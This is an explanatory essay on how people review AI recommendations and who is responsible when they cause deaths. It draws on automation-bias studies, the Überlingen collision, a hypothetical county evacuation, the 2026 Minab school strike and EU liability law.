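People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of a change was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure automation bias alone, though they are often read that way. The share of changes that corrected an error, rather than creating one, is a more useful measure. Among people who had done badly in the practice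 rounds, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased.

Reviewers also help least when a recommendation is wrong, which is when people most need them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* reports a test on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear among people who instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

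Reviewers do better when they have something to check a recommendation against. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* describes people checking whether court filings met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. The AI alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Assisted reviewers accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. They probably did better than Holbrook's participants because they could reread the filings, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture.

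### Blaming the wrong adviser

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested whether reviewers learn from bad outcomes. They had 26 people each play six games of naval strategy, lasting up to seven minutes each, in which the player divided five aircraft between defending one carrier and attacking another. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on defence and another how many to send on attack, and the player had 30 seconds to choose. The final score appeared only at the end.

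Neither adviser gave the best possible advice, but the defence adviser's timing mattered more. That adviser tended to send several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, and players scored higher when they sent aircraft later and a few at a time. After a bad game, though, players who kept the same defensive strategy often delayed their attack, even though attack timing mattered less.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they inferred the blame from changes in play, and a player might delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve. The sample is also small. The finding still matters for evacuations, where a bad result can come from the storm model, the traffic model or the order itself. The county's analysts can rerun their simulation, replacing one piece of advice at a time, to see which change would have changed the result.

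### From volunteers to trained staff

None of these volunteers would have faced an inquiry for a wrong answer, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a simple job for junior personnel, but that argument doesn't extend to a general choosing a campaign plan.

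Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin provide some of the missing evidence. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and were better overall at judging when to trust the algorithm. Training may explain the difference, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The public had also taken the test at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets also had no experience of command in war.

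Experience can even make some errors more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people missed more of a system's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand good recommendations has had time to become complacent, unlike a volunteer who has seen ten random ones. Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle's account of how people form habits that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI will lose the judgement they need to review it. They did not measure any loss of skill.

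The opposite can also happen. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)*, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back towards their old ones. An hour-long experiment can therefore overstate or understate the long-run effect. Laboratory results are good evidence that a kind of mistake exists and that a certain set-up encourages it. To find out how often its own staff will make that mistake, a county needs to run drills with them on the software they use.

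### Rejecting advice that is better than one's own

People can also make mistakes by trusting machines too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the evidence suggests it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Someone can therefore check a recommendation carelessly and still give it too little weight.

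A simple formula shows when review helps. Suppose there are two options and the system recommends the better one with probability a. The reviewer refuses a share c of its bad recommendations and a share r of its good ones. The final decision is then right with probability

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c.

If the system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches half its mistakes but rejects 5% of its good recommendations, the final decision is right 90.5% of the time, slightly better than if she accepted every recommendation. If she rejects 10% of the good recommendations, that falls to 86%. Because good recommendations are nine times as common as bad ones, a reviewer who catches half the bad ones does more harm than good if she rejects more than one in 18 of the good ones.

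That limit applies only if both mistakes do equal harm. If following bad advice kills ten times as many people as refusing good advice, she could refuse just over half of the good recommendations before her refusals killed more people than they saved. How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on both the system's record and the harm each mistake would do.

In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew would have done better to rely on the ship's Aegis combat system, though accounts differ on what the system got right. According to Kahn and colleagues, it had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version, in which the system's recorded data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards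 the ship.

### Überlingen, and when to obey without reviewing

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, while his main phone lines and part of his conflict-warning system were down for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

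Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb. The Boeing's crew received a command to descend from their system and obeyed it. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the command was to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing that the Boeing was descending too. The planes collided about 36 seconds after the first onboard commands, and all 71 people aboard died, most of them children.

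The Tupolev's crew had reason to trust the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar and was giving them a clear order. German investigators later found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. In November 2003, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the onboard advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

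The rule makes sense mainly because two TCAS units coordinate their advice by radio, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. When both crews follow the advice, each can predict how the other plane will move. A crew that decides for itself can end up moving the same way as the other plane and colliding with it. If each crew independently obeyed 90% of the time, both would obey in only 81% of encounters.

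It also helps that the crew has seconds to act, that engineers have tested the system in millions of simulated encounters and many years of flights, and that the problem is narrow. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) distinguish "small-world" problems, whose options and possible outcomes people can list, from "large-world" ones, in which even the goals may be unclear. They add that people often adopt a rule before a hard choice arises so that they have less to work out then. With TCAS, the people who write the rule do the reviewing years before the flight.

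Requiring pilots to follow the system's advice will still lead to some deaths, since even ACAS X's advice caused some near-collisions in simulation. Regulators can justify the requirement if it prevents far more deaths than it causes and if pilots can immediately recognise the exceptions, such as terrain ahead.

Organ allocation rankings are binding for a different reason, which is to stop hospitals from favouring their own patients. This rule has little to do with speed, so there is time to approve exceptions.

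An evacuation has almost none of these features. The county has hours or days to decide, no one has tested the complete recommendation on thousands of real storms, and officials often have information that isn't in the model, such as a road closure. Neighbouring counties need to coordinate because their evacuations may use the same motorway, but they can do so by phone. A war plan is even less like the TCAS case, because an enemy may change its behaviour in response to the plan. In either case, telling staff to always obey the recommendation would remove the one check that might catch a missing bridge or a wrong map.

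### What a briefing should show

A recommendation with a single number gives the reviewer little to work with. Here is a fuller briefing for the invented county, using the care-home figures and leaving out the risk to staff who stay behind:

| Invented briefing | |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Care-home residents shelter and everyone else leaves: 14 expected deaths |
| Range | No deaths if the storm misses (80%), 70 if it hits (20%) |
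| Runner-up | Everyone leaves: 20 expected deaths, with 12 if the storm misses and 52 if it hits |
| What would flip the ranking | A chance of a hit above 40%, or more than 60 residents dying in a hit instead of 30 |
| Left out | Holidaymakers, deaths after the storm passes, and homes that flood or lose power |

The range, unlike the averages, shows that the recommended plan leads to 18 more deaths than the runner-up if the storm hits. In exchange, the plan avoids 12 deaths in the far more likely case that the storm misses. An official may well accept that tradeoff, but she should know about it before approving the plan.

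Analysts can calculate the line on what would flip the ranking. With p for the chance of a hit and s for the number of residents who would die in one, sheltering leads to p × (s + 40) expected deaths and moving everyone leads to 12 + 40p. Sheltering is better as long as

p × s < 12.

The limit is 60 residents at a 20% chance of a hit and 40 at a 30% chance. Neither a 30% chance of a hit nor 45 deaths among residents would reverse the advice alone, but the two together would. A briefing that varied one figure at a time would not show this.

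The reviewer can use the list of omissions to decide what to check first. Here, one flooded home could push resident deaths past the limit, so the reviewer should first ask which homes stand on low ground and which have working generators. The briefing should also list any options the analysts considered and dropped, with the name of whoever dropped each one.

### Does showing uncertainty help?

The best evidence that showing people the probability improves their decisions comes from weather forecasting. In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published experiments in which people played a road company manager deciding each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not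 improve decisions by itself, but advice and probability together gave the best results. The invented county faces a similar choice between the certain cost of a precaution and a possible loss, but it could lose lives rather than money.

Confidence scores on AI advice have a weaker record. In a 2020 study, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that the scores helped people to trust an AI model more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A reviewer who sees "60% confident" and knows nothing else about the case can only guess whether the AI is wrong. Half the players in Parakh and Feigh's game saw confidence scores, but the main analysis pools both groups, so it doesn't show whether the scores helped.

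Listing a system's assumptions may help reviewers less than expected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Explanations have a similar problem. In *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the 150 people surveyed rated truthful explanations as essential or very desirable in an AI that allocates kidneys, but the paper also cites studies in which even experts misunderstood the explanations they received.

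Officials should see the probabilities alongside the threshold at which the advice changes. A 20% chance of a hit is of little use to them unless they also know that the ranking of options changes at 40%. Officials also need a task for checking each assumption, such as phoning the care homes, because people who only read a list of assumptions can feel they have checked them.

### A review in ten minutes

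This version is for a duty officer in the invented county who has one recommendation and very little time:

1. **One minute.** Before looking at the recommendation, write down your own choice and the main fact behind it.
2. **Two minutes.** Check that the analysis used the latest forecast, the right area and the current state of the roads, and that no obvious option is missing.
3. **Three minutes.** Find the assumption most likely to flip the ranking and check it against a source the model did not use.
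4. **Two minutes.** Call someone who would have to carry out the plan, and ask what would go wrong first.
5. **One minute.** Ask what another hour would cost, and whether you can start part of the plan now and stop it later.
6. **One minute.** Approve, change or refuse the recommendation, and record the fact that decided it.

In the first step, the officer writes down a fact that supports her choice as well as the choice itself, because committing to a choice is not enough. Holbrook's participants also committed themselves before hearing the robot, and most changed their answers when it disagreed. If the officer then changes her mind, she should be able to name a fact that outweighs the first one. The system's disagreement counts as such a fact only if she knows its record on similar cases.

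The county should also decide in advance what happens if the ten minutes run out. Otherwise the software's default setting will make that choice.

### A review in a day

With a day, the county can use several people and test the recommendation itself:

1. **First hour.** Two reviewers who did not build the model each write down their preferred option and their reasons, without seeing the ranking or each other's notes.
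2. **Next two hours.** One reviewer checks the inputs with the people who know them, such as road engineers and care-home managers. The other looks for missing options and missing groups of people.
3. **Next two hours.** Analysts test the top two options on newly simulated storms and with a second storm model. They vary the doubtful inputs, alone and in pairs, and break down the deaths by group.
4. **Next hour.** Someone with no stake in the recommendation argues for the runner-up in front of the official who will decide. The analysts have to answer with evidence.
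5. **Next hour.** The official decides and records the reasons, any dissent, and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a chance of a hit above 40% or a failed generator at a care home.
6. **Until the order can no longer change.** A named person checks each new forecast against those events.

The review takes a day, which is half the time left before this storm arrives, so the county should call up buses and drivers while the review goes on. If more people would die because of the delay than the review is likely to save, the shorter review is better.

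Neither procedure has a track record of its own yet, so the county should use drills to test how well its staff carry them out. The missing bridge capacity would be a good fault to plant in a drill, because a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss it but should find it within minutes by asking the road engineers about the route.

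## Who is responsible for acting on a recommendation

Suppose the duty officer in the invented county completes her ten-minute review and approves the plan to shelter care-home residents where they are. The storm hits, one home floods, and 25 residents drown. Nine years earlier, a surveying firm had mapped the home at six metres above sea level instead of two. The software processed the map data correctly, the analyst ran the software correctly, and the officer used her three minutes of checking to find out whether the homes had working generators. When the families ask who is responsible, they could mean at least five different things.

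### What "responsible" can mean

The surveying firm helped cause the deaths, because the county would have moved those residents if the map had shown the right height. The officer, whose approval was the last step before the order, also helped cause them. But someone can cause a death without doing anything wrong, as a careful driver might if a child runs out from behind a parked van.

Someone can have a *duty to prevent* harm that they did nothing to cause. Suppose the county's emergency manager was supposed to inspect every care home each spring but skipped this one. She never worked on the map, but the inspections were meant to catch mistakes like this.

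People deserve *blame* if they did something wrong, or failed to do something they should have done, without a good excuse. The usual excuses are ignorance and lack of control. The officer has a decent excuse if she had time for only one check and sensibly chose the generators, but a poor one if the home's manager had phoned that morning to say there was already water in the car park.

*Legal liability* means that a court can punish someone or make them pay, and it doesn't always follow blame. Employers often have to pay for an employee's mistake even if they did nothing wrong, while legal immunity can protect an agency that behaved badly. Prosecutors charged the owners of St Rita's nursing home with negligent homicide after the drownings there during Hurricane Katrina. The defence blamed the failure of government levees, and a Louisiana jury acquitted the owners in 2007.

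Someone also has to explain what happened. The head of the county owes the families that explanation even if she was on leave that week, and she can begin before a court decides who was at fault.

When an organisation says "a human made the final decision", it identifies one cause of the resulting deaths, but it doesn't show that this person deserves blame or that nobody else does.

### The responsibility gap

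In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do if the operator follows the manual, so when it hurts someone, the maker or the operator is usually at fault. A learning machine can change its own rules while it is running, so neither can fully predict or control it. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

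Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could choose the wrong target, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control it. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that it is wrong to use a weapon in war if no one can fairly be held responsible for its killings, which rules out this aircraft.

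Both philosophers were writing about machines that act by themselves. With software that only advises, a person still has to approve the action, so the argument needs an extra premise about that person:

1. People deserve blame for a death only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning system's output depends on patterns in its training data that no one wrote, so its developers could not have foreseen this particular bad recommendation.
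3. The official who approved it had no way to tell that it was bad.
4. The system itself can't deserve blame.
5. Someone ought to answer for the death.
6. So there is a death for which someone ought to answer, but for which nobody deserves blame.

The usual reply is that someone chose to rely on the system. When a drunk driver decides to drive, he can foresee that he might hit someone, even if he can't foresee whom. If tests show that the county's software recommends the worse option in 5% of cases, the officials who adopt it can likewise foresee bad recommendations, though not when they will come. If nobody tested it, the officials chose to rely on software with an unknown error rate, which is worse. Either way, they made their choice months before the storm, without the time pressure that helps to excuse the duty officer.

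The reply also applies to the officer's lack of control. She had ten minutes and few sources of information, so she couldn't tell that the recommendation was bad, and someone in the county had decided that she would work under those conditions.

But it doesn't cover every case. Suppose the old method picked the worse option in 15% of cases and the new software does so in 5%, and the county tested the software properly and gave its reviewers enough time. Officials foresaw the remaining mistakes and were right to accept them, so it is hard to blame them when one of those mistakes kills someone. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such mistakes to failures within an engineer's agreed tolerance. A bridge that met a sensible standard can still collapse in an exceptional flood, and its engineers may have done nothing wrong.

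That seems right for a bridge, because the people who cross it also benefit from it. It is less convincing in war, where one side sets the tolerance and civilians on the other side bear the risk.

The premise that someone ought to answer for the death is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone ought to explain the decision, compensate the families and correct the map, or that someone must deserve blame. The county can do everything in the first reading without finding anyone to blame, and the second is false because some deaths are accidents. This leaves only a narrow gap in responsibility. Officials who answer for real decisions are more likely to find that many people deserve some blame and each can point to the others.

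### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in a 1980 article. He preferred to ask what each person did, what they knew and what else they could have done. He thought that blaming whoever holds the top post can let off subordinates who knew better, and that blaming the organisation as a whole can let off everyone in it.

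On this approach, "I only advised" is a poor excuse if the adviser could foresee that officials would follow the advice. Other people's involvement doesn't reduce the adviser's blame either, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. If two analysts in the invented county notice the missing bridge capacity and both keep quiet, each is as much to blame as if only one had noticed.

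Italian courts had trouble assigning responsibility after the L'Aquila earthquake, but eventually distinguished scientific advice from what an official tells the public about it. In March 2009, a commission of experts met in the city to discuss a series of small tremors. Six days later, a large earthquake killed 309 people, and some families said their relatives had stayed indoors because officials had reassured them. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. It upheld part of the case against the official, who had told a television interviewer that the tremors posed no danger, and cut his sentence to two years.

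Adding more checks doesn't always help. If five people each catch half of the errors they see, and they work independently, only about 3% of errors get past all of them. But if all five rely on the same database entry, a mistake in that entry can get past them every time. Each person may also take less care because four others are checking.

In a 2014 article, Thompson proposed making particular officials responsible for the design of their organisation, including the arrangements that let mistakes through. In the invented county, an official with this responsibility would have to explain why nobody in nine years had compared the map with the homes' real heights, even if she had no part in the order to shelter.

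### The moral crumple zone

If nobody has that job, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

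One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed operators only that the plant had sent a signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software had failed to identify her correctly, that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and that the company's safety culture was inadequate. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who may well have deserved blame, was the only person to face a criminal charge. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023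 and received three years' probation.

To judge an operator fairly, an investigator has to consider whether the operator had the means to do the job. Experiments have found that people often follow bad advice from a machine. Suppose a county gives its duty officer ten minutes to review a recommendation, no second source to check it against, and a form to sign. Her managers can foresee that she will approve some bad recommendations, and her signature then does more to shift blame onto her than to protect anyone.

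### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. But in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

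Counts of the dead range from 156 to 180. ABC Color lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker, a total of 156. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 victims, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media reported 168. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives an official Iranian range of up to 180. The two highest figures date from the first weeks, when nobody outside Iran could check them. Airwars's range is better supported because the group matched deaths to individual people.

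The Pentagon had not released the conclusions of its review by 27 November, according to ABC Color. The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the review until after the November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from officials who spoke anonymously, so the full text could change that account.

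The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026, planners still listed the site as military. Human Rights Watch describes a report that Centcom officers worked out the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

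The planners were also in a hurry. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. This time they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software, which combines more than 150 data sources. The school site was one of the recommended targets for the first day.

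Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. The officials' account and Palantir's denial can both be true, because a contract can leave the quality of the data to the government while users believe the software checks it for them. Someone in the Pentagon should have found out whether that belief was correct. Palantir may also have been able to notice that users believed this, since some of its employees worked at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

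Staff cuts had removed another check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped work on updating the lists of places US forces must not strike, and that staff already knew the lists were out of date.

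If these accounts are right, the failure at Minab came from a wrong record that people had the means to check. It is not an example of the gap that Matthias described, because it did not depend on a learning system behaving in a way nobody could predict. The New Indian Express points out that intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target while sharing the same false belief about it. Their checks all relied on one entry, which makes this a case of the many-hands problem.

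An analyst or targeting officer who approved one site among a thousand could easily be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Blaming the AI would be equally convenient for the people who set the timetable, cut the reviewers or left the record uncorrected. Iran told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to prioritise targets and supply coordinates on 28 February, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). Iran is a party to the war and was citing published reports, and its claim doesn't establish that either product caused the mistake about the school.

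Earlier American cases ended with little individual punishment. After a gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within a month and later decided to punish no one. Explaining Minab has taken far longer, and members of both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

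The known failure at Minab was in the data and the checking. No first-hand report shows that a simulation influenced the choice of target, and it has not been established whether one played any part. Military planners do use computer models to estimate how many civilians an attack might kill. If a model had treated the school as a barracks, its estimate would have left out the pupils, and running it again would not have corrected the error.

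In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission called the failure to update the databases and confirm the target more than negligence. It said the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, its findings don't bind anyone, and the White House and State Department rejected them.

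Awareness of the risk is the hardest part of that finding to establish. The anonymous officials described staff who were confident that the site was military, and confident people don't think they are taking a substantial risk. But a commander can know that a database contains many old records without knowing which ones are wrong, just as the invented county could foresee mistakes without knowing when they would come. Much here depends on whether that general knowledge is enough for recklessness, and the unpublished review may contain the best evidence on who had it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

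### The law of war and the gap in American policy

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Human Rights Watch says the same duty is part of customary law and applies to the war in Iran.

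Rank partly determines which measures are feasible. Lawfare quotes the view that a measure open to a very senior commander may be far beyond the authority of a junior one. For example, a launch crew can't rebuild a database, but the head of a command can order that no site goes on the target list until someone has looked at a recent picture of it.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is an excuse. An article in Just Security argues that a wrong classification can't make a school a lawful target, however confident people were in the classification. Others would excuse a mistake that was honest and reasonable. An American tribunal at Nuremberg took a similar approach in 1948, when it judged General Lothar Rendulic's destruction of property in northern Norway by the facts as they had appeared to him.

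Even the more lenient view requires the checking to have been reasonable. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to make sure the input data was recent would itself breach the duty of precaution. Prospect notes that the use of a guided missile means planners had selected the target in advance. The attacker also chose the date, so time pressure is a weak excuse.

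Criminal guilt requires more than a breach of this duty. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, whereas the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. A state is responsible for its forces' violations even when no individual is guilty, and even if it bought the software from a private company.

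Victims may still find no court that can help them. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had worked on the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because federal law excludes claims arising from wartime combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Relatives of the Minab victims have begun a civil case in Tehran, which had its first hearing in late November, but they would have difficulty enforcing a judgment against the United States.

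American policy on autonomous weapons does little to define how people should review an AI's targeting recommendations. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets rules for testing and senior review. It applies to weapon systems, and a planning program that ranks targets for people to approve is not normally one, so it can fall outside those rules even if each approval takes a few seconds. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do apply to such software and make staff responsible for exercising "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they set no minimum time for a review and no maximum age for the data.

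### European rules on oversight and liability

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of *high-risk* systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, a duty directly relevant to outdated records.

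None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system used only to plan strikes would remain exempt after those dates. Evacuation software is a borderline case because the Act's list includes systems that set priorities for sending out emergency crews but doesn't clearly include advice on whether to evacuate a county.

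The new Product Liability Directive starts sooner. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people, or the relatives of someone who died, can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimants show that a defect is likely.

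Suppose the invented county were in the EU, and a bug in new evacuation software had dropped the flooded home from the map. The families could claim compensation from the supplier, and the supplier couldn't reduce what it owed them by showing that the duty officer had also been careless.

The wrong height on the map is a harder case because the directive does not treat information on its own as a product, although a live data feed that the software needs can count as part of one. A survey that the county bought separately nine years ago would probably fall outside the new rules. Courts will also have to decide whether a bad recommendation reflects a defect or bad luck, since even perfect software would sometimes recommend the option that turned out worse. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so a claim that officials were careless still depends mainly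 on national law.

### Who owes what

The duties below are partly legal and partly moral, and some go further than any one law requires.

| Role | What they owe before and during the decision | What they must explain if people die |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leader | Enough time, staff and authority for real checks, and a named person for each role | Why the organisation worked this way |
| Person who adopts the system | A written statement of its purpose, and tests for that purpose | Why the evidence justified relying on it |
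| Owner of the data | A date on every record, corrections, and a way for doubts to reach the people who use the data | When anyone last checked the record, and who doubted it |
| Supplier | A plain statement of what the software does not check, and repairs to known faults | What it told users, and what it knew about how they used the software |
| Modeller | A list of the assumptions that could reverse the ranking | Why the model used them |
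| Analyst | Current inputs, the range of outcomes, the runner-up and the omissions | What the briefing left out |
| Independent reviewer | A check against a source outside the system | What they checked, and what they had no time to check |
| Person who decides | A reason for following, changing or refusing the advice | Why that reason was good enough at the time |
| Person who carries out the decision | A report of any fact that contradicts the plan, and refusal of a clearly unlawful order | What they saw, and whom they told |

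The supplier's duties should be clearly separated from the data owner's. At Centcom, some staff apparently thought Maven checked for outdated intelligence, while Palantir said that finding such faults was not its job. One sentence in the training material could have corrected the staff's belief. Drills could also include an outdated record to test whether anyone notices it.

### The record to keep at the time of decision

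After a death, people's memories of what they knew tend to change, and the software may have changed too. The person who decides should therefore complete a short record before the outcome is known. This one is for the invented county:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, time and authority | Care homes shelter, everyone else leaves. Monday, 10:40. Duty officer, under the county emergency plan |
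| Advice received | Saved copy of the briefing, with the software version and the names of the analyst and reviewer |
| Options compared | Shelter residents: 14 expected deaths. Move everyone: 20 |
| Age of the key data | Storm forecast: two hours. Road closures: this morning. Heights of care homes: nine years |
| Checked outside the system | Generators, by phone, at all the homes |
| Not checked, and why | Heights of the homes. No time before the order |
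| Reason for the decision | Moving residents would probably kill 12 people even if the storm missed |
| Dissent | The transport supervisor wanted to move the home nearest the river |
| What would reopen it | A chance of a hit above 40%, a failed generator, or water at any home |

The row on the age of the data might have saved the 25 residents. An officer who had to write "nine years" beside the heights could have called the homes to ask about flooding as well as generators, or asked someone else to call after the order went out. A similar row for each target in Iran, with the date of the last picture anyone had checked, would have made an outdated record easier to spot.

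Staff can also use a record to avoid blame. If they expect lawyers to read it, they may write less about their doubts, or list every conceivable risk so that nobody can say they missed one. The county can reduce this by keeping the form to one page and not punishing people for an honest entry under "not checked". Nobody should be able to edit the record afterwards. Anyone correcting it should add a new entry with the time and their name.

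The record also has to last long enough for someone to use it. Once the AI Act's duties apply, organisations will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. The Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, so a county that deletes its files after six months could destroy evidence that the families or its own duty officer would need.

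## Judging a decision after people have died

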